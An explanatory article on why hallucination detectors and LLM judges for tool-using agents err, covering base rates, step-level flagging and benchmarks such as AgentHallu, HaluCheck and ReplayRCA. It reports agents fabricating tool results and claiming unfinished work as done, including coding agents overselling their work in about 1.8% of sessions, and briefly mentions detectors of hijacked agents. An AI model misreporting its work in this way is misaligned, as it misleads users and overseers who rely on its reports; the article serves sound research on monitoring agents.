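# Why hallucination detectors for LLM agents make mistakes

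## What a hallucination detector for an agent does, and how its mistakes are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task in steps and can call tools, such as a web search, a file reader, a command line, or a company's database. Like chatbots, agents hallucinate, meaning they present things as real that have no basis. Besides inventing facts, an agent can make up the result of a search it never ran or claim to have finished a job it never did.

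A hallucination detector is any method that labels an agent's output, or some part of its work, as hallucinated or not. Companies and researchers use detectors to stop a run before it does harm, to pick out runs that a person should review, and to compare agents with one another. A detector's mistakes are either false positives, where it flags sound work, or false negatives, where it misses a hallucination. How often each happens depends on the detector, the definition of hallucination it applies, how rare hallucinations are where people use it, and how many separate judgments it makes about one run.

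### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a thought (what to do next, and why) and an action, usually a call to a tool. The harness, the software around the model, runs the call and passes back the observation, meaning whatever the tool returned. One thought, action and observation make up a step, and the full record of a run is its trajectory. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find the total on a printing firm's March invoice and enter it in the accounts. A sound trajectory might run like this:

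| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice should be in the March folder | List the files in the March folder | One file from the printing firm |
| 2 | The total will be in that file | Open the file | Text of the invoice, with a total of €1,840 |
| 3 | The total belongs in the accounts | Write 1,840 in the firm's row | Row updated |

The agent then reports that the invoice came to €1,840 and that the figure is in the accounts.

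The agent could have made a mistake at any point. While planning, it might have assumed that the firm bills in dollars. It might have called the file reader with a file name it made up, read €1,840 as €1,480, or skipped step 3 and still reported that it had entered the figure.

In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) sorted such errors by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution (choosing and calling tools), perception (taking in what comes back), memorization and, where several agents work together, communication. They write the loop as a set of equations. At step t, the agent has a goal g and a belief state b_t, its current picture of the situation. From these it forms a plan, p_t = Φ(b_t, g), and from the plan and belief state it chooses an action, a_t = E(b_t, p_t). The environment changes, and the agent updates its belief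 state using its memory, the action, a new observation and any feedback. If an agent misreads the total as €1,480 in step 2, it therefore carries that figure into step 3, and the accounts can still be wrong even if it does everything right there. Lin and colleagues found that most studies had looked at a single pass through the loop, and that work on detecting agent hallucinations was scarce compared with work on preventing them.

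An error can also become harder to detect as later work builds on it. For *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), researchers planted 346 hallucinations in a four-stage pipeline of agents and checked after each stage whether their instruments could still find them. They found 70.5% of them at all four stages. They found another 10.7% only at the first stage, and 9.0% could no longer be found after the second. A check of the final output alone would have missed both groups.

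Some hallucinations are caused as much by the harness as by the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines 469 runs of proprietary models that went wrong without any tool call being executed. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run without calling the tool, and the answer stated a result that no tool had produced. A detector should catch this easily if it compares the answer with the observations, but if it sees only the answer, it has to judge whether the answer sounds right.

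### True, or supported by the evidence

Suppose the invoice is for €1,840. One agent never opens the file and reports €1,840 as a guess. Another agent opens the file with a faulty reader, which returns €1,340, and reports that amount. Which agent hallucinated depends on whether a hallucination is a false claim or a claim unsupported by what the agent read.

Researchers distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the instructions and evidence the agent had. A factuality detector compares the reported total with the real invoice, so it passes the lucky guess and flags the €1,340. A faithfulness detector compares the report with the trajectory. It flags the lucky guess, because no observation contains a total, and passes the €1,340, because the tool returned that figure. The two detectors disagree about both agents even though each applies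 its own standard correctly.

The better standard depends on what the user wants to know. A user about to pay the invoice needs the right amount, but one deciding whether to let an agent handle next month's invoices should probably worry more about the agent that guesses.

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), any definition has to specify a reference world that settles what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for cases where sources conflict. Most definitions in use leave these things unstated. In the invoice example, the only disagreement is over whether the invoice or the tool's output is the reference. Usage varies accordingly. Of 91 papers covered in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), 40% count any factual error as a hallucination, 35% count only confident errors, and 21% count unfaithfulness to a source. AgentHallu, a test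 set for agents, uses the correctness of the final answer as its criterion, while *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) classifies agent hallucinations under faithfulness.

Real agents make many true statements that their trajectories don't support, and some of these may be lucky guesses. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 230 real requests for financial analysis to 18 combinations of model and harness, and split the responses into individual claims. An LLM-based auditor then checked whether the trajectory supports each claim, and whether outside evidence confirms or refutes it. The benchmark counts a claim as hallucinated only if the trajectory does not support it and outside evidence refutes it. An agent that repeats a tool's error has not hallucinated by this rule, though the error can still lower its quality score. The benchmark classes true claims without support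 separately, as "verified but ungrounded".

Many unsupported claims are true. If Zhou and colleagues had flagged every unsupported claim as a hallucination, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the flags would have been on claims that outside evidence confirmed. The choice of standard can also reverse the ranking of two agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in 0.9% of its responses, but 14.78% of its claims were true and unsupported. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the Pi harness, hallucinated in 41.7% of its responses, and 1.48% of its claims were true and unsupported. A detector that checked only for support in the trajectory would have made Astra look less reliable than Flash.

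### What a benchmark score refers to

A benchmark for detectors is a set of cases with known labels, and its builders must settle all of this in advance. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a meta-study of hallucination benchmarks, argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together and is weak evidence about the detector alone. They compare benchmarks by where the errors come from, which kinds of error the labels distinguish, and what unit each label applies to.

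Some benchmarks collect errors that models made in ordinary use. Others provoke errors, as PsiloQA does by withholding the text a model needs to answer the question. Still others plant errors by editing a sound text or having a model write a false one. Qiu and colleagues planted theirs, explaining that natural hallucinations are relatively infrequent, hard to predict and expensive to label, whereas the person who plants an error knows exactly where it is. However, a detector may pick up on signs that an error was planted, and Belikova and Rykov warn that performance on planted errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones.

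Many benchmarks record only whether a statement is hallucinated, so they don't distinguish a statement that contradicts its source from one that adds something the source never mentions. How a benchmark treats different kinds of error can affect its results considerably. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which tests programs that look for hallucinated references in scientific papers, counted a real paper listed under the wrong conference as a hallucination. When the results were re-scored without counting such entries as hallucinations, a different program came first.

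A detector's score also depends on the unit being labelled. In one example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, names or sentences. Their study covers text in general, not agent trajectories specifically, but the problem is if anything worse for agents, because a label can apply to a claim, a step or an entire run. In *AgenticFinBench*, the share of hallucinated claims ranges from 0.03% to 2.38% across the 18 combinations, while the share of responses with at least one such claim ranges from 0.9% to 47.0%. The response-level shares are higher because a long response contains many claims, and one hallucinated claim is enough for the whole response to be counted.

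### Where detectors get their evidence

The most common detector is probably the LLM judge, a language model prompted to judge whether an answer or trajectory contains a hallucination. A trained classifier learns the same task from labelled examples and tends to do best on cases that resemble them. Some detectors check the agent's claims against documents or the environment itself, for instance by opening the accounts to see whether the figure is there. Repeated sampling asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning, on the theory that invented details vary from one attempt to the next. Internal probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, so they need access that the makers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders.

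Qiu and colleagues distinguish reference-based detectors, which consult outside evidence, from reference-free ones, which estimate reliability from the model itself. Repeated sampling and probes are reference-free. They work without evidence to check against, but they don't measure truth directly. With repeated sampling, for example, an agent that guesses €1,840 every time can look reliable because its answers are consistent, even if the guess is wrong.

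### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a researcher tries out a detector on 200 trajectories, of which half contain a hallucination, and gets these counts:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Sound | 10 (false positives) | 90 (true negatives) | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 out of 90, or 89%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of sound trajectories that it flags, here 10 out of 100. This rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 10 out of 90. The two are close in this example but can be very far apart in practice.

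F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and is 0.84 for this detector. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. If one case in ten was hallucinated, a detector that flagged every case would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, so its F1 would be 0.18.

Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, and the user picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random hallucinated case scores higher than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The detector in the table has only two possible scores, flag and pass. It ranks a pair correctly when it flags the hallucinated case and passes the sound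 one, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs. It gives both cases the same score in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of pairs. Its AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.26 / 2 = 0.85.

### When hallucinations are rare

Half of the trajectories in that test were hallucinated, and Qiu and colleagues balance their test sets in the same way. A balanced test set is sensible for measuring a detector's recall, but a user can learn very little from it about how many flags will be right in ordinary use.

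Write π for the base rate, the share of all cases that really are hallucinated, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N cases, πN are hallucinated and the detector flags πrN of them. The other (1 − π)N are sound, and it flags (1 − π)fN of those. Precision is the first kind of flag divided by all flags:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With r = 80% and f = 10%, as in the table, 10,000 trajectories give the following:

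| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% | 0.59 |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% | 0.14 |

The detector and its AUROC of 0.85 are the same in every row. Statisticians have known for decades that precision depends on prevalence, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces this to 1980 work on the base-rate fallacy. It is still easy to overlook when a paper leads with an AUROC.

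The ratio of true flags to false ones is π/(1 − π) × r/f. At a base rate of 2%, the first factor is 1/49, so a detector has to be 49 times as likely to flag a hallucinated case as a sound one for half of its flags to be right. The example detector is only 8 times as likely to do so. If its recall stayed at 80%, its false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half of its flags to be right.

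Existing tools are a long way from that. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of hallucinated references in conference submissions. At that rate, the best independent checker they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reaches a precision of about 16%, and it does so by flagging so few references that it misses more than half of the false ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 catches 83.7% of the false references but also flags 41.1% of the genuine ones, so its precision is 4.0%.

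The same arithmetic holds for agent trajectories. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies detectors of attacks rather than hallucinations, but their job is similar. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of trajectories and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision rose to 0.117 when all the trajectories without attacks were plainly harmless, and fell to 0.039 when all of them were hard cases. So a detector's false positive rate also varies with the cases it is tested on, and a rate from a benchmark with easy sound cases will be too optimistic.

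The base rate of hallucinations seems to vary widely in actual use. According to *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an LLM judge found severe overselling, such as reporting unfinished work as done, in 1.8% of real coding sessions from the public collection SWE-chat. At that base rate, about 13% of the example detector's flags would be correct. But the 1.8% figure leaves out milder cases and is itself the output of a detector. The financial agents that hallucinated in up to 47.0% of their responses are near the high end, where even a mediocre detector would have respectable precision. A user needs to know the base rate to work out a detector's precision.

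### When one flag condemns the whole run

Many detectors judge a trajectory step by step, and it is natural to flag the whole trajectory if any step is flagged. Longer sound trajectories are then more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags a sound step with probability f, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, it flags a sound trajectory of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. With a false positive rate of 5% per step, that is about 23% for 5 steps, 64% for 20 steps and 92% for 50 steps. To keep the rate for a whole 20-step trajectory at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.26%.

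This also inflates recall. A detector that ignored the trajectory and flagged 5% of steps at random would flag 64% of 20-step runs, whether or not they contained a hallucination. A reader who saw only its recall might think the detector was useful.

The formula assumes that a detector's mistakes at different steps are independent, which is probably a poor assumption. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-valuator* that the scores such detectors give to successive steps are generally not independent. Whatever confuses a detector in step 4, such as an unusual file format, is likely to still be there in step 5. If its mistakes cluster in the same few runs, it flags fewer sound runs than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where it wrongly flags either every step of a run or none, the share of sound runs flagged stays at 5%.

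Their experiments still show the build-up. They used LLM judges that estimate, after each step, whether the run will end in a correct answer, so they were detecting any kind of failure, not just hallucination. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 40% and got 60%. One remedy is to set the threshold using whole trajectories. Sadhuka and colleagues took runs known to have succeeded, noted the most suspicious score in each, and put the threshold where only the permitted share of those scores would exceed it. This method does not need to assume that steps are independent, because the data already include any dependence between them.

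The false alarm rate on HotpotQA fell to 12%, but recall, the share of failed runs the judge caught, also fell, from 84% to 36%. Sadhuka and colleagues recovered most of the lost recall by replacing the raw score with an estimate of how much likelier the whole sequence of scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. This method caught 78% of the failures at a false alarm rate of 31%. It needs a few hundred trajectories with known outcomes to set the threshold, and its guarantee covers only new runs that resemble those trajectories.

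## AgentHallu: language models asked to find the step where an agent went wrong

Once a detector has flagged a run, its user will probably want to know where the run went wrong so they can fix it. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can find that point. The judge gets a question and the full trajectory of an agent that tried to answer it. The judge then has to decide whether the final answer is hallucinated and, if so, name the first step that introduced the error and explain the cause.

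The benchmark contains 693 trajectories, 443 with hallucinations and 250 without. They average 7.6 steps, and the longest has 43. Liu and colleagues generated them with seven agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses such as Magentic-One and SmolAgents), running mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The tasks include trivia, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and sequences of calls to simulated software. The errors arose as the agents worked and were not inserted afterwards.

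### Wrong answers and root steps

Write y(τ) for the final answer of a trajectory τ, and y* for the correct answer. Liu and colleagues call the trajectory hallucinated if y(τ) ≠ y*. To find the step to blame, imagine replacing step t with a correct version and letting the agent carry on from there, which produces a new trajectory τ_t. Every step whose correction leads to the right answer is a candidate, and the root step t* is the earliest candidate:

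t* = min { t : y(τ_t) = y* }

In one AgentHallu example, an agent has to name the academic publisher of a paper. In step 1 it understands the question but guesses "Elsevier" and writes the guess into its plan. Its later searches start from that guess and never confirm it, and in step 4 it answers "Elsevier", which is wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, acting as the judge, recognized that the run was hallucinated but blamed step 4 because the agent had named Elsevier without evidence. That description of step 4 is accurate, but the root step is step 1, where the agent first made the guess.

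This is a factuality standard, so the same run would count as correct if the publisher had really been Elsevier. A mistake counts as a hallucination even if the agent made nothing up. One agent correctly worked out a term of a sequence as a decimal but converted it to the wrong fraction. Another asked its user about a bird in a video and repeated the user's answer, a king penguin, when the bird was a rockhopper.

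The judge also lacks the correct answer, which makes the task harder because it may need to solve the problem itself to determine whether the agent did. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 220 failed agent runs. A judge given the whole record at once found the failing step in 28.1% of runs when it also had the correct answer and in 22.7% when it did not.

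### How often the judges were right

Liu and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best at deciding whether a run was hallucinated, with a macro-F1 of 70.2%, against 48.5% for random guessing. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hallucinated runs and the F1 for sound ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at naming the root step, which it did correctly in 41.1% of hallucinated runs, against 8.7% for random guessing.

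The F1 does not show in which direction a judge errs, but the other published figures do. Let r be the share of hallucinated runs that a judge flags and s the share of sound runs that it passes. GPT-5 has a macro-recall of 73.2%, so (r + s)/2 = 0.732. Its accuracy is 70.6%, so (443r + 250s)/693 = 0.706. Solving the two equations gives r = 0.64 and s = 0.83. The same calculation works for the other proprietary models:

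| Judge | Hallucinated runs missed | Sound runs flagged | Root step right, all hallucinated runs | Root step right, hallucinated runs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36% | 17% | 32.7% | 51% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 26% | 35.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 52% | 41.1% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 43% | 36.3% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28% | 45% | 33.4% | 46% |

A judge identifies a step only in the runs it flags, so every hallucinated run it misses also counts as a failure to find the step. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more root steps than GPT-5 only because it flagged more runs. When either model flagged a hallucinated run, it identified the right step about half the time. But Gemini also flagged more than half of the runs without hallucinations. If only 2% of runs were hallucinated and the cases were equally hard, about 7% of the runs GPT-5 flagged would be hallucinated,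 compared with about 3% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged.

The eight open models did much worse. Their average on the root step was 10.9%, barely better than guessing.

Liu and colleagues deliberately selected hard cases. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B label each trajectory, discarded every trajectory on which all four fully agreed, and then evaluated the same four models, among others, on the rest. If the four had correctly agreed on 300 of the discarded hallucinated runs, putting those runs back would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the root step from 41% to 65%. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how well a judge would do on ordinary runs. The filter also complicates comparisons between models, because it removed runs that all four labelled correctly, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet might have failed on some of those.

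Liu and colleagues found that judges had an F1 about 18% lower on *AgentHallu* than on three older datasets of single answers. They attribute the gap to the length of the trajectories and the wider range of errors, but they had also removed the easiest trajectories, and that probably explains part of the gap.

### Why judges miss the root step

The judges' success depended heavily on the kind of error. The last column gives the average accuracy of the five proprietary models on the root step:

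| Category | What goes wrong | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent starts from invented facts or sets itself the wrong subgoals | 67 | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | It searches for the wrong thing, finds false material or distorts it in a summary | 82 | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | It draws a wrong conclusion or miscalculates | 118 | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | It adopts a false statement from the user | 73 | 47.9% |
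| Tool use | It omits a call, makes a needless or conflicting one, or gets the arguments wrong | 103 | 11.6% |

*AgentHallu* reports in its introduction that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11.6% on tool use, but its results table lists Gemini at 14.6% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet highest, at 19.4%. GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below the 7.2% from random guessing.

Liu and colleagues suggest that tool-use errors are hard because the judge would have to keep track of the state of the environment, and the text of a trajectory shows that state only in part. In one run, an agent operating a vehicle through tool calls released the brake pedal when nothing in its plan required it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the run sound. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, which would have meant giving some judges access to the environment and comparing. (The StateMirror system takes this route for coding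 agents, by checking their tool calls against the real files.)

Chen and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of missing information. Their traces record everything each part of the system received before it acted, including its instructions and the messages it could see. When they left only the outputs, accuracy fell from 28% to 16% for a judge that read the whole trace, and from 30% to 17% for a judge that could look things up in it. They also let a judge rerun the system from a suspect step, which raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. At least in their systems, a complete record helped the judge more than the ability to rerun the system.

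Longer runs may also make the root step harder to find. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of *AgentHallu* runs with up to 5 steps and in 23.9% of runs with 11 or more. The average for three judges fell from 29.9% to 11.4%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that distracting context builds up and hides the step. But a longer run also gives the judge more steps to choose from. Someone picking a step at random would be right 20% to 33% of the time in a run of three to five steps, and at most 9% of the time in a run of 11 or more. Relative to chance, GPT-5 did better on the long runs. Long runs may also come from harder tasks. Isolating the effect of distraction would require adding harmless steps to the same run and checking whether the judge's answer changed.

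The third explanation, which the Elsevier example illustrates, is that once a judge accepts a premise introduced in an early step, the later steps look reasonable until the wrong answer appears. The judge then blames the step containing that answer. Liu and colleagues support this with individual cases, several of which follow the same pattern. In the penguin case, the DeepSeek judge blamed step 10, where the agent gave its answer, instead of step 8, where the user's false statement came in.

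Later work backs this up. In the traces that Chen and colleagues collected from Magentic-One, judges found 8% of the failing steps that lay in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call the problem downstream contamination: an early mistake can look harmless while the failed recovery attempts it causes are conspicuous. They built a correction for it. Their method gives each step a suspicion score, S, based on a language model's internal representation of the step, and then adjusts it:

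adjusted score of step i = S_i + γB_i

Here B_i is the average score of later steps, weighted by how much attention the model pays to step i when it reads them, and γ sets the strength of the correction. A step that doesn't look suspicious can therefore rank first if many suspicious later steps depend on it. With a small open model, the method found the failing step in 47.6% of the shorter logs in the Who&When benchmark and 34.5% of the longer ones. The best competing method reached 39.7% and 21.8% with the same model. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also found that the correction contributed to the gain, which suggests that judges are drawn to the consequences of an error.

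Other methods have an LLM work out which steps depend on which before it picks the faulty one. *FALAT* (2026) reports that searching these dependencies consistently improves on direct prompting. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings in step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings in step 16, and step 19 reports the resulting count. The LLM judge checks whether each step had a correct alternative that would have made the run succeed. It picks step 16, which matches the human label.

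### The whole trajectory or one step at a time

Liu and colleagues also tried showing the judge the trajectory one step at a time. They gave the judge step 1 and asked whether that step contained a hallucination that could lead to a wrong answer. If the judge didn't flag step 1, they added step 2, and so on. They stopped at the first flag and took the flagged step as the judge's answer.

This raised the average accuracy in finding the root step from 24.3% to 36.6% across GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 went from 32.7% to 42.7%, which is higher than any model scored when judging whole trajectories. Judging step by step probably helps because a judge that has not yet seen the wrong answer can't blame the step that states it. However, the judge has to reread the early steps many times, which increased the average input from 6,312 to 17,514 tokens, the word fragments that providers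 bill by.

Step-by-step judging hardly changed the F1 for the whole run, even though a single false alarm is enough to flag a sound run. GPT-5's score fell by 1.7 points and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 1.0, while Qwen3-32B's rose by 0.4.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Their judge found the right step in 28.1% of runs when it read the whole trace and in 16.7% when it went step by step. For SWE-Agent, a system that repairs software, the figures were 29.6% and 6.8%. They suspect their traces are so long that the later prompts exceeded what the model could use effectively. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran both methods with GPT-4o and two small open models on five sets of failed runs. Judging step by step did better in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, including five of the six that used Chen and colleagues' traces. The better method seems to depend on the judge and the set-up as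 well as the length of the run, so anyone choosing between them would do well to try both on runs like their own.

### How firm the labels are

All these scores assume that there is one right step and that the label identifies it. *AgentHallu* defines the root step by an experiment, correcting a step and letting the agent continue, but its labels come from people reading the trajectory. An LLM drafted a correct solution and suggested a root step, then a human annotator checked the suggestion. Before discussion, the annotators agreed on whether a run was hallucinated in 98.9% of cases, but agreed on the step in only 77.9%. Agreement on the step fell to 69.2% for general-assistant tasks. Annotators might have agreed less without the LLM's suggestions.

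Other teams report more disagreement. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they considered responsible for the failure in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code. In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a single label mark reasonable answers as wrong, and that judges score much better when several of their answers are compared with the labels of several experts. Some of that improvement is surely because a match is more likely with more answers and more labels. Models also disagree with each other. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for the root step of 1,496 failed runs, and all three agreed on 766 of them (51%).

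Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Chen and colleagues blame the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent invents a fact and a later component that is supposed to check facts lets it through, they blame the checker, whereas Liu and colleagues would blame the agent that invented it. A judge's answer about the same log could therefore be right in one benchmark and wrong in the other.

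Some failures can't be traced to a single step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to look for the step that put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 11.1% of them. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the step usually labelled as the error is the one where it gave up. Judges won't necessarily use this convention unless told to. Explaining it to one judge raised its accuracy on a set of airline tasks from 41% to 85%. The same problem may affect *AgentHallu*, where 32 of the 103 tool-use errors are calls that the agent should have made and didn't. A missing call is hard to assign to a step, which could explain some of the very low scores on tool use.

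A judge can also score well without working out where the agent went wrong. On some of the sets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, is right 67% to 96% of the time. Liu and colleagues compare their judges with random guessing but not with such a rule.

Wording alone is less likely to give away the errors in *AgentHallu* than those in benchmarks with planted errors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) used a test set that mixes planted and natural errors, and trained a simple classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time. It located 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read everything up to that turn, located 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A benchmark with only planted errors would therefore have ranked the classifier above GPT-4.1,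 even though the classifier cannot compare one step with another. Qiu and colleagues also ask judges for the earliest hallucinated step, but their trajectories contain planted errors.

### Newer judges, and a test by replay

The models tested as judges in *AgentHallu* are now more than a year old. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on Who&When, the benchmark from which Liu and colleagues took the idea behind their definition. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. Judging from the percentages, there were only 28 longer logs, so a single log changes a score by almost four points. Every run in Who&When failed, and the judge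 doesn't have to detect that first, so these scores should be compared with the roughly 50% that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved on the *AgentHallu* runs they flagged. The benchmarks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by carrying out the experiment that Liu and colleagues only describe. It uses 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. The judge is told that the run failed and must pick a step and supply a better action. Canale and Soulis then restore the shop to its state just before that step, substitute the new action and let the same agent finish the job five times. The judge's score is the agent's success rate with the new action minus its success rate when it repeats the original action, so the judge gets no credit for luck.

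xAI's Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 current models, raising the success rate by 51.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it by 42.9 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which ran below its highest reasoning setting, by 36.1. With only 62 runs, none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Canale and Soulis also scored the models by whether they chose the same step as most of the others, which is roughly what scoring against a label would measure. GPT-6 Astra ranked first by that method, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43.

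One run shows that the root step can be hard to identify. An agent handling a late delivery sent the customer an incomplete email in step 43. Nine of the models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 instead corrected step 34 by having the agent look up an order it had skipped, and the agent succeeded in three of five. *AgentHallu* defines the root step as the earliest one whose correction makes the result right, but the definition does not specify how often the correction must work, so it is unclear whether step 34 qualifies.

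## HaluCheck: planted errors, and whether reasoning, web search or training help the judge

The people who labelled *AgentHallu* initially disagreed about the root step in more than a fifth of cases. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in HaluCheck, the benchmark they present in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, by planting errors in sound material themselves. HaluCheck has about 42,000 pairs of a sound case and a hallucinated version of it, in English and Chinese. Roughly a third are agent trajectories and the rest are factual texts. Qiu and colleagues compared 14 LLM judges on the benchmark, then tested whether a judge improves if it reasons before answering, sees web search results or is trained on examples.

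### How the errors are planted

Most of the factual texts are Wikipedia passages or answers to factual questions. Qiu and colleagues first measured which details LLMs tend to get wrong, and found high error rates, especially for numbers and dates. They then told LLMs to change these kinds of details and make the errors obvious, moderate or subtle. One obvious error turns an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 into a Norwegian one formed in 1985. A subtle one moves a song from 1941 to 1942, shortens its run from 29 weeks to 28, and adds an unsupported magazine citation. Another 1,000 passages describe things that do not exist.

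The agent trajectories come from five public collections made for training agents. An LLM changed one turn in each and then rewrote the later turns so that the run still made sense. The errors are of three types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent builds its plan on an unsupported premise | Looking for an actor's science fiction film, it decides to try Australian productions first because he is Australian |
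| Tool use | It invents a tool or parameter, or passes an input that does not fit the task | On a web page, it clicks "YES" when it should click "Next / Find Your Destination" |
| Perception | It misreads, omits or distorts what a tool returned | A database gives an author's ID as 5, and the agent reports 8 |

If the judge flags a trajectory, it also has to name the earliest hallucinated turn. In the prompt's example, an agent is asked for a flight from London to Paris but searches for flights to Berlin, then presents the result as a flight to Paris. The judge should name the search turn.

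Planting an error gives an exact label because the software stores the original wording, the new wording and its position, but the label covers only the planted error. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that cases labelled sound can contain natural hallucinations, and that an LLM told to hallucinate sometimes does not.

Some of HaluCheck's planted errors also appear to be invalid. Qiu and colleagues had three LLMs rate every planted error and kept only those that all three rated highly. People then inspected 100 cases from each set and judged about 98% of the changes to texts valid, but only 92% of the changes to English trajectories and 84% of those to Chinese ones. If an invalid change leaves no real hallucination, even a perfect judge would score only about 96% on the English trajectories and 92% on the Chinese ones.

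The subtlety grades are instructions to the LLM that wrote the error, and they don't always match how hard the error is to catch. On text, the judges caught 88% of obvious errors, 77% of moderate ones and 82% of subtle ones. Perhaps the invented details in the subtle cases stood out.

### Half a point for "uncertain"

A judge can answer that a case is hallucinated, that it isn't, or that it is uncertain. A correct verdict earns one point, a wrong one nothing and "uncertain" half a point:

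accuracy = (correct verdicts + 0.5 × "uncertain" answers) / all cases

Giving half a point for "uncertain" can hide how accurate a judge's verdicts are. On English text, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 65% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 82%. But GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" in 56% of cases, and its verdicts in the rest were right 84% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash almost always gave a verdict and was right 82% of the time.

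The rule also gives a judge no reason to abstain. If a judge gives a case a 70% chance of being hallucinated, flagging it earns 0.7 points on average, while "uncertain" earns 0.5. Since there are only two labels, the more likely one always earns at least half a point on average. If a wrong verdict lost a point instead of earning nothing, abstaining would score better whenever the judge was less than 75% sure. The prompt doesn't include the scoring rule, so the rule probably didn't influence the judges' answers, but a judge still can't raise its expected accuracy by abstaining when it is unsure.

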